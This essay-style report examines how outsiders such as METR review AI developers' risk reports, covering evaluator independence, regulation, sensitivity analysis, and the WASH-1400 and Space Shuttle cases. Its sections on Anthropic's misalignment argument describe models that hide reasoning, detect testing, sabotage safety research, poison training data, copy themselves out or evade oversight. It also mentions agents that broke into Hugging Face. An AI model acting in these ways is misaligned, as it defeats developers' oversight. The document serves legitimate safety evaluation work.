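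GovAI also wants the assessments to cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. This is a sensible minimum for assessing the risk that a company loses control of its own systems. It would do little for the worked example, in which outsiders misuse a released model, because an evaluator could cover all three topics without examining the number of attempts, the safeguards against misuse or the uplift.

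### Who pays, and whether evaluators stay independent

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its policy is to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

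Critics can still make a serious case against this arrangement without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Their first concern is social ties. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Edwards, also speaking to Krywko, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". People in the field also change employers often, so an evaluator may be assessing a future employer or a friend's current one. The contributors' notes to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, list one writer who is now at Anthropic and one adviser who is now at OpenAI.

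Financial ties can also be indirect. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so losing a company's goodwill would affect more than one assessment. METR's published summary of the donation rule mentions employees but not former employees or outside investors, who may also have become rich from a developer's success.

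METR is also small, with about 25 technical staff listed besides its leadership. The November assessment took roughly half a person-year and covered a company whose products and research change every few weeks. Chiodo's standard is that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles missing from the audit team. METR falls far short of that standard, and every other nonprofit probably does too.

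METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the assessment, and no law obliges it to invite METR back. An evaluator that expects to need access next year has a reason to soften its criticism this year. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has fixed funding and a legal right to information, which partly protect it from this pressure.

METR's record of criticism is the best reply to the charge of capture, but it is only a partial one. In the May review, METR found Anthropic's case inadequate and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in that review, and again in the November review of the same threat. Those conclusions may have been correct, but a captured evaluator might also criticize the details and accept the overall conclusion.

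Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues more generally that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although METR published neither its prompts nor its code. Her answer is good where the evidence is public, but it mostly fails for the November assessment because Anthropic had removed the evidence that outsiders would need.

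Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. An evaluator could have one team gather evidence inside the company and a separate off-site team write the verdict. A developer could commit to several years of access and give public notice before ending it. Capture is harder to prevent because auditors surely need to talk to staff, as Chiodo argues, and people who talk every day tend to become friendly. Keeping all evaluators off site would protect their independence but leave them with only the documents the company chose to send.

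### What laws and commitments require

Most outside assessment is still voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, each agreeing to hire an external auditor by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. If the company pays the auditor, as "hire" suggests, the auditor will be more dependent on it than METR is on Anthropic.

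California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it. It also gives government bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" and report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Large developers must disclose the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

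The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. But testing a model produces only some of the inputs to a risk figure. In the worked example, an evaluator could measure the uplift carefully without checking whether the developer should have assumed 10 attempts a year or 20.

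None of these three arrangements requires an outsider to re-derive a developer's risk figure, so a company could comply with all of them and still be the only one to have estimated the overall risk.

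## Reviewing a developer's risk argument claim by claim

METR has developed a procedure for adversarial review in its work on Anthropic's risk reports, starting in October 2025. Its reviewers break a report into claims, grade each one, list their disagreements, and exchange drafts with the company before they publish.

### Grades and drafts

Each claim can get three grades. The grade for adequacy of information depends on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps it could easily have filled. The grade for rigour depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic's confidence matches the strength of the evidence. The grade for agreement depends on whether the reviewers believe the claim, and they can use evidence from any source to decide, so they may agree with a claim that they graded poorly for rigour.

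METR also rates each issue it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue makes some claim meaningfully uncertain, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion.

In the first review, of Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, METR graded 16 claims. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with the other two, and found no critical issues. One of the two was the claim that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to do the planning needed to hide a bad motive without writing any of it down. METR replied that a model might learn to act on a bad aim without putting it into words, especially if training had discouraged it from stating such aims.

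METR had some factual basis for this objection because it had asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about things like deception. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the report would probably have missed this.

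Two other significant issues remained in the published review. METR thought Opus 4 might recognise when someone was testing it, which would make Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour less informative than the company claimed. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of two kinds of sabotage: tampering with safety research and poisoning the training data of later models. If either was easy, the model's limited abilities would be less reassuring.

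METR couldn't confirm everything it was relying on. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models. The review would have been much less reliable if Anthropic had set out to mislead the reviewers.

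The first review took about ten weeks, and both documents changed during that time. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the 12 published issues were new, so more than half of the original 23 had been dropped. The published review doesn't list the dropped issues, so readers can't tell how often Anthropic supplied better evidence, reworded a sentence, or persuaded METR to change its mind.

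METR was more open about this in 2026. In March it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. Each review has an appendix on how the two differ, and METR promised another update if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places.

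Reviewers who rate issues one at a time can miss the combined effect of those issues. In the worked example, the developer's estimate is 0.001 events a year and the tolerance is 0.005. Doubling either the number of attempts or the uplift raises the estimate to 0.002. If the two safeguards fail together, it rises to 0.005, which is only just acceptable. No single change would be critical, but all three together give 0.02, four times the tolerance.

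### The survey behind "very low"

An argument's weaknesses are easiest to see when most of it depends on one piece of evidence, as in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the danger level. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

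According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, the most important question put to staff was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%, so even a unanimous result would have shown only that staff thought it less likely than not, which is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

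The first answers weren't unanimous, because five of the 16 participants chose something higher. Anthropic contacted those five individually and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different".

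METR rated the follow-ups a minor issue. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but it had seen summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. However, the follow-ups could bias the result even if every conversation was fair, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Such follow-ups can hardly ever make the result more worrying, and here they affected nearly a third of the answers, so "minor" seems too lenient.

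METR also criticised the wording of the survey. The form stated that staff's answers would help to rule a higher danger level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Either could have led staff to understate what the model could do. More seriously, METR's own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. A finer scale wouldn't solve that problem, because sixteen answers of "1%" would still be weak evidence if staff are poor judges of what a model could do with better tools.

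METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. It pointed out that research could speed up enormously without full automation. An AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences because it assumed AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, as its reviewers lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to examine it in depth themselves.

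These are METR's grades for the main steps of the argument, from the updated version of its review:

| Claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, and isn't very close to doing so | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

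METR accepted the starting point and the conclusion, but was unsure about the step that connects them. It wrote that it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had to rely solely on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately sent METR some useful material, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR would still have needed the other evidence to agree.

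The months of public use came after Anthropic had released the model. METR's agreement in May is therefore good evidence about Opus 4.6, but we can learn little from it about whether Anthropic had adequate grounds for its rating in February. A developer can't wait for months of public use before deciding on a release, and a model used only internally never has any. METR's review also didn't apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

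The grades for information also need careful reading. METR at first rated the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue. It dropped that issue from the updated version, along with a minor one about the missing word "modest", because it expected Anthropic to correct both. That left no issues with the presentation. Both corrections made the report more accurate, but neither added evidence about the risk. The list of issues can therefore shrink only because the wording improved, which is a good reason for METR to recommend that readers use the original version.

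METR found the evidence inadequate but rated no issue as critical, because it uses that rating only for issues likely to affect the conclusion. By May, outside evidence supported the conclusion whether or not Anthropic's argument did. METR said that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. It would be clearer to rate each issue by how much it weakens the developer's own argument, and to let outside evidence affect only the grade for agreement. Under that rule, the survey's lowest answer would probably have been a critical issue, because Anthropic's main evidence was compatible with a risk far above "very low".

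### How Anthropic breaks down misalignment risk

In August 2026, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally than before, in eight numbered claims. The argument starts with the expected harm from misaligned models, after accounting for Anthropic's efforts to prevent it, and divides this into parts that add up to the total. Most of it concerns misalignment that arises by accident in training and does harm through one of eight routes, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic covers the rest with two short claims, that it hasn't overlooked any important routes and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

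The eight routes can involve three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic has already seen in its models. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, which means that it would affect a model in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic in effect multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and the chance that nothing does stop it. The ratings are roughly these:

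| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Anthropic's breakdown uses ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low", which a reviewer can't multiply to get the size of the risk. The breakdown is still useful because each rating has its own argument and the table shows where the case has little margin for error. For example, Anthropic claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. Its case for that row therefore depends mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

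Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It claims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each one alone. Several moderate pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they would go wrong for different reasons. But the experience with earlier models and the tests of current ones both rely on the assumption that a misaligned model would have shown some sign of it. The two safeguards in the worked example raise the same problem.

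The argument therefore depends most on the first of the eight claims, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic means that they probably can't deliberately undermine its oversight without leaving signs. The claim isn't one of the quantities in the table, but many of the ratings depend on it, because the company repeatedly argues that it has looked for serious misalignment and hasn't found it.

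Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has serious hidden misalignment, and then a search finds no sign of any. If the search would catch a misaligned model 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it would catch one only 20% of the time because such a model is good at hiding, the chance falls only to about 8%, nearly 15 times as high. A model that is good at hiding would also be harder to stop, so wrongly assuming that it hides badly would make both estimates too low. If the chance of failing to stop it were 90% rather than 30%, the product of the two chances would be about 44 times as high as estimated.

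Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. METR had raised much the same worry about Opus 4 a year earlier.

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

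The reviewers' reasons overlapped with the company's. Anthropic's first claim is about what models can't do, and the company also argued that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about how much reassurance would remain if that argument stopped working. Good alignment or strong safeguards might keep the risk low even after a jump in capability, but limited capability becomes a weaker reason with each better model. It is also getting harder to demonstrate. METR warned in 2025 that ruling out dangerous capabilities would soon take harder and more realistic tests, and a few months later Anthropic was relying on a survey because most of its tests had become too easy for its models.

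### How a review should state its result

In both May and October, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the support for it inadequate. A company could truthfully quote only the agreement, and a busy reader might remember only that. The table of grades makes this easier because it puts "agree" in its own column next to the claim that the risk is very low, without showing that the agreement depends on evidence from outside the report.

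*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the October result in a heading as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The summary is fair, but it leaves out the reason for the affirmation, so someone who reads only the heading can't tell that the affirmation might not hold for the next model.

METR's November 2026 review is a better guide. It opens with a bold sentence that states both METR's agreement and its main reservation, about the early warning threshold, so anyone quoting only half has to cut the sentence off at the "but". The May summary also put both in one sentence, but at the very end, after a long list of issues.

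A reviewer should say, preferably in the opening sentence, whether the developer's own evidence supports the rating, and whether the reviewer believes the rating and why. The May review could have opened with "Anthropic's report does not establish that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low, but we believe it is, because of our own tests and months of public use." The October review could have opened with "The risk is probably low because these models aren't capable enough, but Anthropic's methods might not have revealed a higher risk." The next sentence should name the models the verdict covers, since people will keep quoting the verdict after the company has released others.

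Reporting only the criticism would also be misleading. Readers could take "the evidence is inadequate" as a warning about the model, but METR didn't think Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Someone deciding whether to keep using Opus 4.6 mostly needs to know whether the conclusion is right, while the quality of the argument matters for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report.

If the developer has published a number, the reviewer can be more exact. In the worked example, a reviewer who had seen only the two safeguards' separate failure rates could write: "The evidence fits a risk of 1 in 200 a year as well as it fits the developer's 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 200 is the highest risk the tolerance allows." This is far more useful to whoever has to approve the model than being told that the claim about safeguards has one significant issue.

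## Testing the inputs for optimistic assumptions

A reviewer who has the developer's formula and inputs can vary the inputs and check whether the estimate stays below the tolerance. The simplest tests take a few minutes in a spreadsheet, but the results are easy to misread.

### Listing the assumptions

Before changing any numbers, a reviewer should know what the estimate depends on. US intelligence analysts find out with a key-assumptions check, one of the techniques in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. They write down everything that has to be true for a conclusion to hold, including things nobody thought worth stating, and then question each item. For the worked example, the list might begin like this:

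| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The logs show nearly all attempts | Careful attackers escape detection | Too low |
| The two safeguards fail independently | Skilled attackers beat both | Too low |
| Real attackers gain as much as volunteers in a trial | They have different skills and more time | Either way |
| Attackers who get through gain an average uplift | They are probably the most skilled | Either way |
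| All misuse has to pass the two safeguards | Someone steals the model | Too low |

The formula multiplies the average share of attempts that get through by the average uplift, which is correct only if an attacker's chance of getting through is unrelated to how much the model helps them. This assumption is easy to miss because it isn't one of the three inputs. If the people who get through gain twice as much from the model as the average attacker, the true risk is twice the estimate, even though every input is correct. If they are experts who hardly need the model, the true risk is lower.

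The last column is there because a reviewer who looks only for optimism will tend to produce a figure that is too high.

### Changing one input at a time

Next, reviewers usually replace one of the developer's inputs with a less favourable value and leave the others unchanged. They can also work backwards from the tolerance to find each input's switching value, the value at which the decision would change. The term comes from UK government appraisal. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching values* gives the Treasury definition as the point at which uncertain costs or benefits would make a different option the preferred one.

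For attempts, the switching value is 0.005 ÷ (0.02 × 0.005) = 50 a year. The others follow in the same way:

| Input | Developer | Reviewer | Estimate with only this input changed | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 20 | 0.002 | 50 |
| Share getting past both safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.005 | 10% |
| Uplift | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

Each switching value is five times the developer's input, because the formula only multiplies its inputs and the developer's risk estimate is a fifth of the tolerance. A fivefold error is much more plausible for some inputs than for others. Even the reviewer expects only 20 attempts, well below the switching value of 50, but the reviewer also believes that 10% get through, which is equal to the switching value for that input.

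Switching values also help people who can't supply their own estimate. A security specialist might have no idea whether to expect 10 attempts or 20, but be quite sure there won't be 50.

None of the reviewer's inputs pushes the estimate above the tolerance on its own, though the 10% share brings it right up to the limit. That share depends on the stronger safeguard's failure rate, which is also an estimate. If the true rate were 12% and the safeguards always failed together, the developer's other inputs would give 0.006 events a year, which exceeds the tolerance.

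### Changing inputs together

The developer could report all of this accurately and conclude that the estimate is robust. The conclusion would be wrong, as the full set of combinations shows:

| Attempts and uplift | 2% get through | 10% get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the developer | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Attempts from the reviewer | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Uplift from the reviewer | 0.002 | 0.010 |
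| Both from the reviewer | 0.004 | 0.020 |

Three of the eight combinations exceed the tolerance, and all three include the 10% share. Using the reviewer's figures for only attempts and uplift gives 0.004. So the developer could be wrong about both and the risk would still be within the tolerance, but if the safeguards fail together, an error in either one is enough to exceed it.

Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who has long worked on this subject, argues that changing one input at a time is a poor test of almost any model. Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric argument. If a model has three inputs, every combination of them is a point in a cube. Someone who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube, so they never reach the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once.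 The ball fills 52% of a three-dimensional cube, but its share shrinks as inputs are added. With ten inputs, Saltelli (2016) concludes, the usual test leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues found in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that 42% of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore the range of inputs properly.

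The 99.75% figure overstates the problem for very simple formulas. In the worked example, the reviewer's inputs raise the estimate by factors of 2, 5 and 2, and multiplying these gives 20 without testing any combinations. The error comes from comparing each result with the tolerance separately. But many real models do more than multiply their inputs. For example, if staff check suspicious conversations by hand, a rise in attempts could overwhelm them and let a larger share of attempts through. Testing one input at a time can miss that effect completely.

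### Finding the inputs that matter most

A model with 40 inputs has far too many combinations for a table. A reviewer can instead give each input a range of plausible values, have a computer draw thousands of random combinations, and calculate how much of the variation in the results comes from each input. This is variance-based sensitivity analysis. Its basic measure is the first-order index:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

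Here Y is the estimate and X_i is one of the inputs. E[Y | X_i] is the average estimate when X_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. The index is the variance of this average across values of X_i, as a share of the estimate's total variance.

If the developer's and reviewer's values for each input in the worked example are equally likely, each of the eight combinations has the same chance. The average estimate is then 0.00225 when 2% of attempts get through and 0.01125 when 10% do. The variance of those two averages is 0.00002025, and the variance of all eight estimates is about 0.0000357. Dividing the first variance by the second gives an index of 0.57 for the share of attempts that get through. The indices for attempts and uplift are 0.14 each.

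The three indices add up to 0.85, and the other 15% of the variance comes from inputs acting in combination. An input's total-effect index also includes the variance from every combination it takes part in. For the share getting through, this index is 0.70. A reviewer with time for only one investigation should therefore find out whether the safeguards fail together.

These indices depend heavily on the range chosen for each input. If the reviewer had trusted the developer and let the share vary only between 1.8% and 2.2%, its index would have been 0.04, and the most important input would have looked like the least important. Saltelli describes a safety model for the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water would take a very long time to seep down through the rock. Evidence then emerged that the rock's permeability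 could be four orders of magnitude higher. No sensitivity analysis could have revealed this problem, because the new value was so far outside the tested range.

### Safeguards that fail together

An attempt has a 10% chance of beating the stronger safeguard. To get the chance that it beats both, multiply that 10% by the chance that an attempt that beats the stronger safeguard also beats the weaker one. If the safeguards fail independently, this is the weaker safeguard's ordinary failure rate of 20%, so the chance of beating both is 2%. If they are fully dependent, it is 100%, so the chance of beating both is 10%.

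Safeguards can be dependent without any technical connection between them, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from an expert, who beats the stronger safeguard 55% of the time and the weaker one 65% of the time, while everyone else beats them 5% and 15% of the time. Overall, the safeguards still fail 10% and 20% of the time. Even if the safeguards fail independently for each attacker, the share of attempts that beat both is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15, or about 4.3%, which is more than double the developer's figure.

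With the reviewer's figures for attempts and uplift, the estimate reaches the tolerance when 2.5% of attempts get through both safeguards. The estimate stays within the tolerance only if the weaker safeguard stops at least 75% of the attempts that beat the stronger one, compared with the 80% it would stop under independence. A test team could rule out full dependence with a handful of attacks that beat the stronger safeguard. Telling a 75% stop rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence would take about 500 such attacks, and so about 5,000 attacks in all.

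### The WASH-1400 reactor study

Nuclear engineers had the same problem on a larger scale. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400, which tried to calculate the chance of a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. Too few reactors had run long enough to measure this directly, so the study traced how failures of valves, pumps, power supplies and people could combine to melt a reactor's core, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. It put the risk of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its press release, the NRC said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

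Critics attacked both the study and its summary. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the NRC set up an outside review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not determine whether WASH-1400's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. WASH-1400 gave its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of 5, and the group could not say how much larger it should have been. The group blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and uncertainties that the WASH-1400 team had not carried through to the end of the calculation. The team had also examined only two reactors in detail, and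 extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

The group's best example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which help to shut a reactor down. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, all three fail together once in a million times. WASH-1400 treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. The ordinary average would have been one in two million, 500 times as high, and the study gave no good reason for using the geometric mean instead.

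The practical error was probably much smaller. A later estimate used 659 reactor-years of operation, during which a test in Germany had found one shutdown system out of action. The estimated failure rate was only four to five times WASH-1400's.

Lewis and colleagues recommended giving bounds instead of a single number when the data are this poor. In the worked example, until someone has tested the safeguards together, that would mean reporting that between 2% and 10% of attempts get through.

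The group also found errors that overstated the risk. WASH-1400 gave operators hardly any credit for improvising during an accident, as they had done successfully during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The reviewers couldn't weigh these cautious assumptions against the optimistic ones, so they declined to say whether the total was too high or too low.

The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable, according to the policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It sent the review to everyone known to have received the study and said it would attach the review to all future copies. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank types of accident, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis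 for a regulatory decision. They also had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on those probabilities.

This was a sensible response, though a later director of reactor regulation recalled that it "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Small coolant leaks and operator error both contributed to the accident. WASH-1400 had identified both as important risks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation neglected those findings.

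In a reply to the review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high. The estimate could also be too low, but by less than a factor of 4. The paper agreed that the error bands were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

Experience since then suggests that the study was too optimistic. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the study's figure. Two of the three came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the study's. Three accidents is a small sample, and one was at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor quite unlike the two in the study. But if 1 in 20,000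 had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of losing a space shuttle. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

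Feynman checked the low figure against the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early failures of new designs were left out, and that with special care NASA might get below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

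For the main engines, the people closest to the hardware didn't agree either. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. NASA management again said 1 in 100,000. A reviewer who had asked only the manufacturer's engineers would have thought management's figure was ten times too low, but the consultant's estimate was at least a thousand times higher than management's.

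Feynman also found an optimistic assumption that looked like a cautious one. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's solid rockets on earlier flights. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. The erosion was evidence that the design had failed, and one of these seals later failed and destroyed Challenger.

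NASA's retrospective risk estimates were far worse than even the engineers' figure. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. It found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't yet dealt with the main dangers. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays the figures from a newspaper report: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight, also from Hamlin's work.

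We can't tell from the flight record whether 1 in 10 is closer to the truth than the engineers' 1 in 100. The shuttle completed 24 flights and was lost on the 25th, which is about equally likely at either rate and over 700 times less likely at management's. The retrospective figure of 1 in 10 depends on engineering knowledge that NASA gained later, some of it from the loss of Columbia in 2003. That makes it the better-informed estimate, but also means a reviewer in 1985 couldn't have calculated it.

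### How a review can go wrong

A reviewer who starts from the developer's model will probably keep its structure and question only its numbers. WASH-1400's analysis of the Browns Ferry fire contains a mistake that this kind of review can miss. Four relief valves stopped working five and a half hours into the fire because they had run out of compressed air. The study team assumed instead that the valves failed at random at a steady rate, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Varying the five and a half hours wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the team had set the failure rate from that observed time. The answer would have been 63% whether the valves had lasted four hours or seven.

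The reviewer in the worked example has the same weakness, because the figure of 1 in 50 comes from the developer's formula and would share any mistake in it. The best remedy is for reviewers to write down their own account of how a catastrophe could happen, with a rough estimate, before they open the developer's report. They can leave a dated copy with someone else so they can't quietly adjust it later.

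Sensitivity tests also can't detect a scenario that no input represents. If someone could steal the model and run it without safeguards, the worked example would not include that danger, however widely the reviewer varied the three inputs. Reviewers can look for missing scenarios by working backwards from the catastrophe through everything that could cause it, and by studying near misses.

Reviewers will still miss some routes to harm, so they should also ask how much risk the missing routes would have to add to reach the tolerance. In the worked example, they would need to add 0.004 events a year, which would make the total five times the developer's estimate. Benjamin and colleagues compared early risk with what a model of the known dangers would have shown. Early risk was about 5 times higher for the shuttle just before Challenger, 4 to 10 times higher for nuclear reactors and about 10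 times higher for the first Soyuz-type rockets. The ratio was close to 1 for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor. A factor of five is therefore quite plausible for a new kind of system, but it is only a rough guide for AI misuse, where the missing dangers include people actively looking for a way in.

Some scenarios are missing because risk models focus on hardware rather than people. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, point out that even the shuttle studies done after Challenger put the risk of failure many times too low, and they attribute much of this to leaving out human causes. They were promoting their own method, which scores factors such as inadequate testing, but anyone reviewing a developer's safeguards should still ask what happens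 if staff forget to switch one on, as Anthropic's staff did with its filters.

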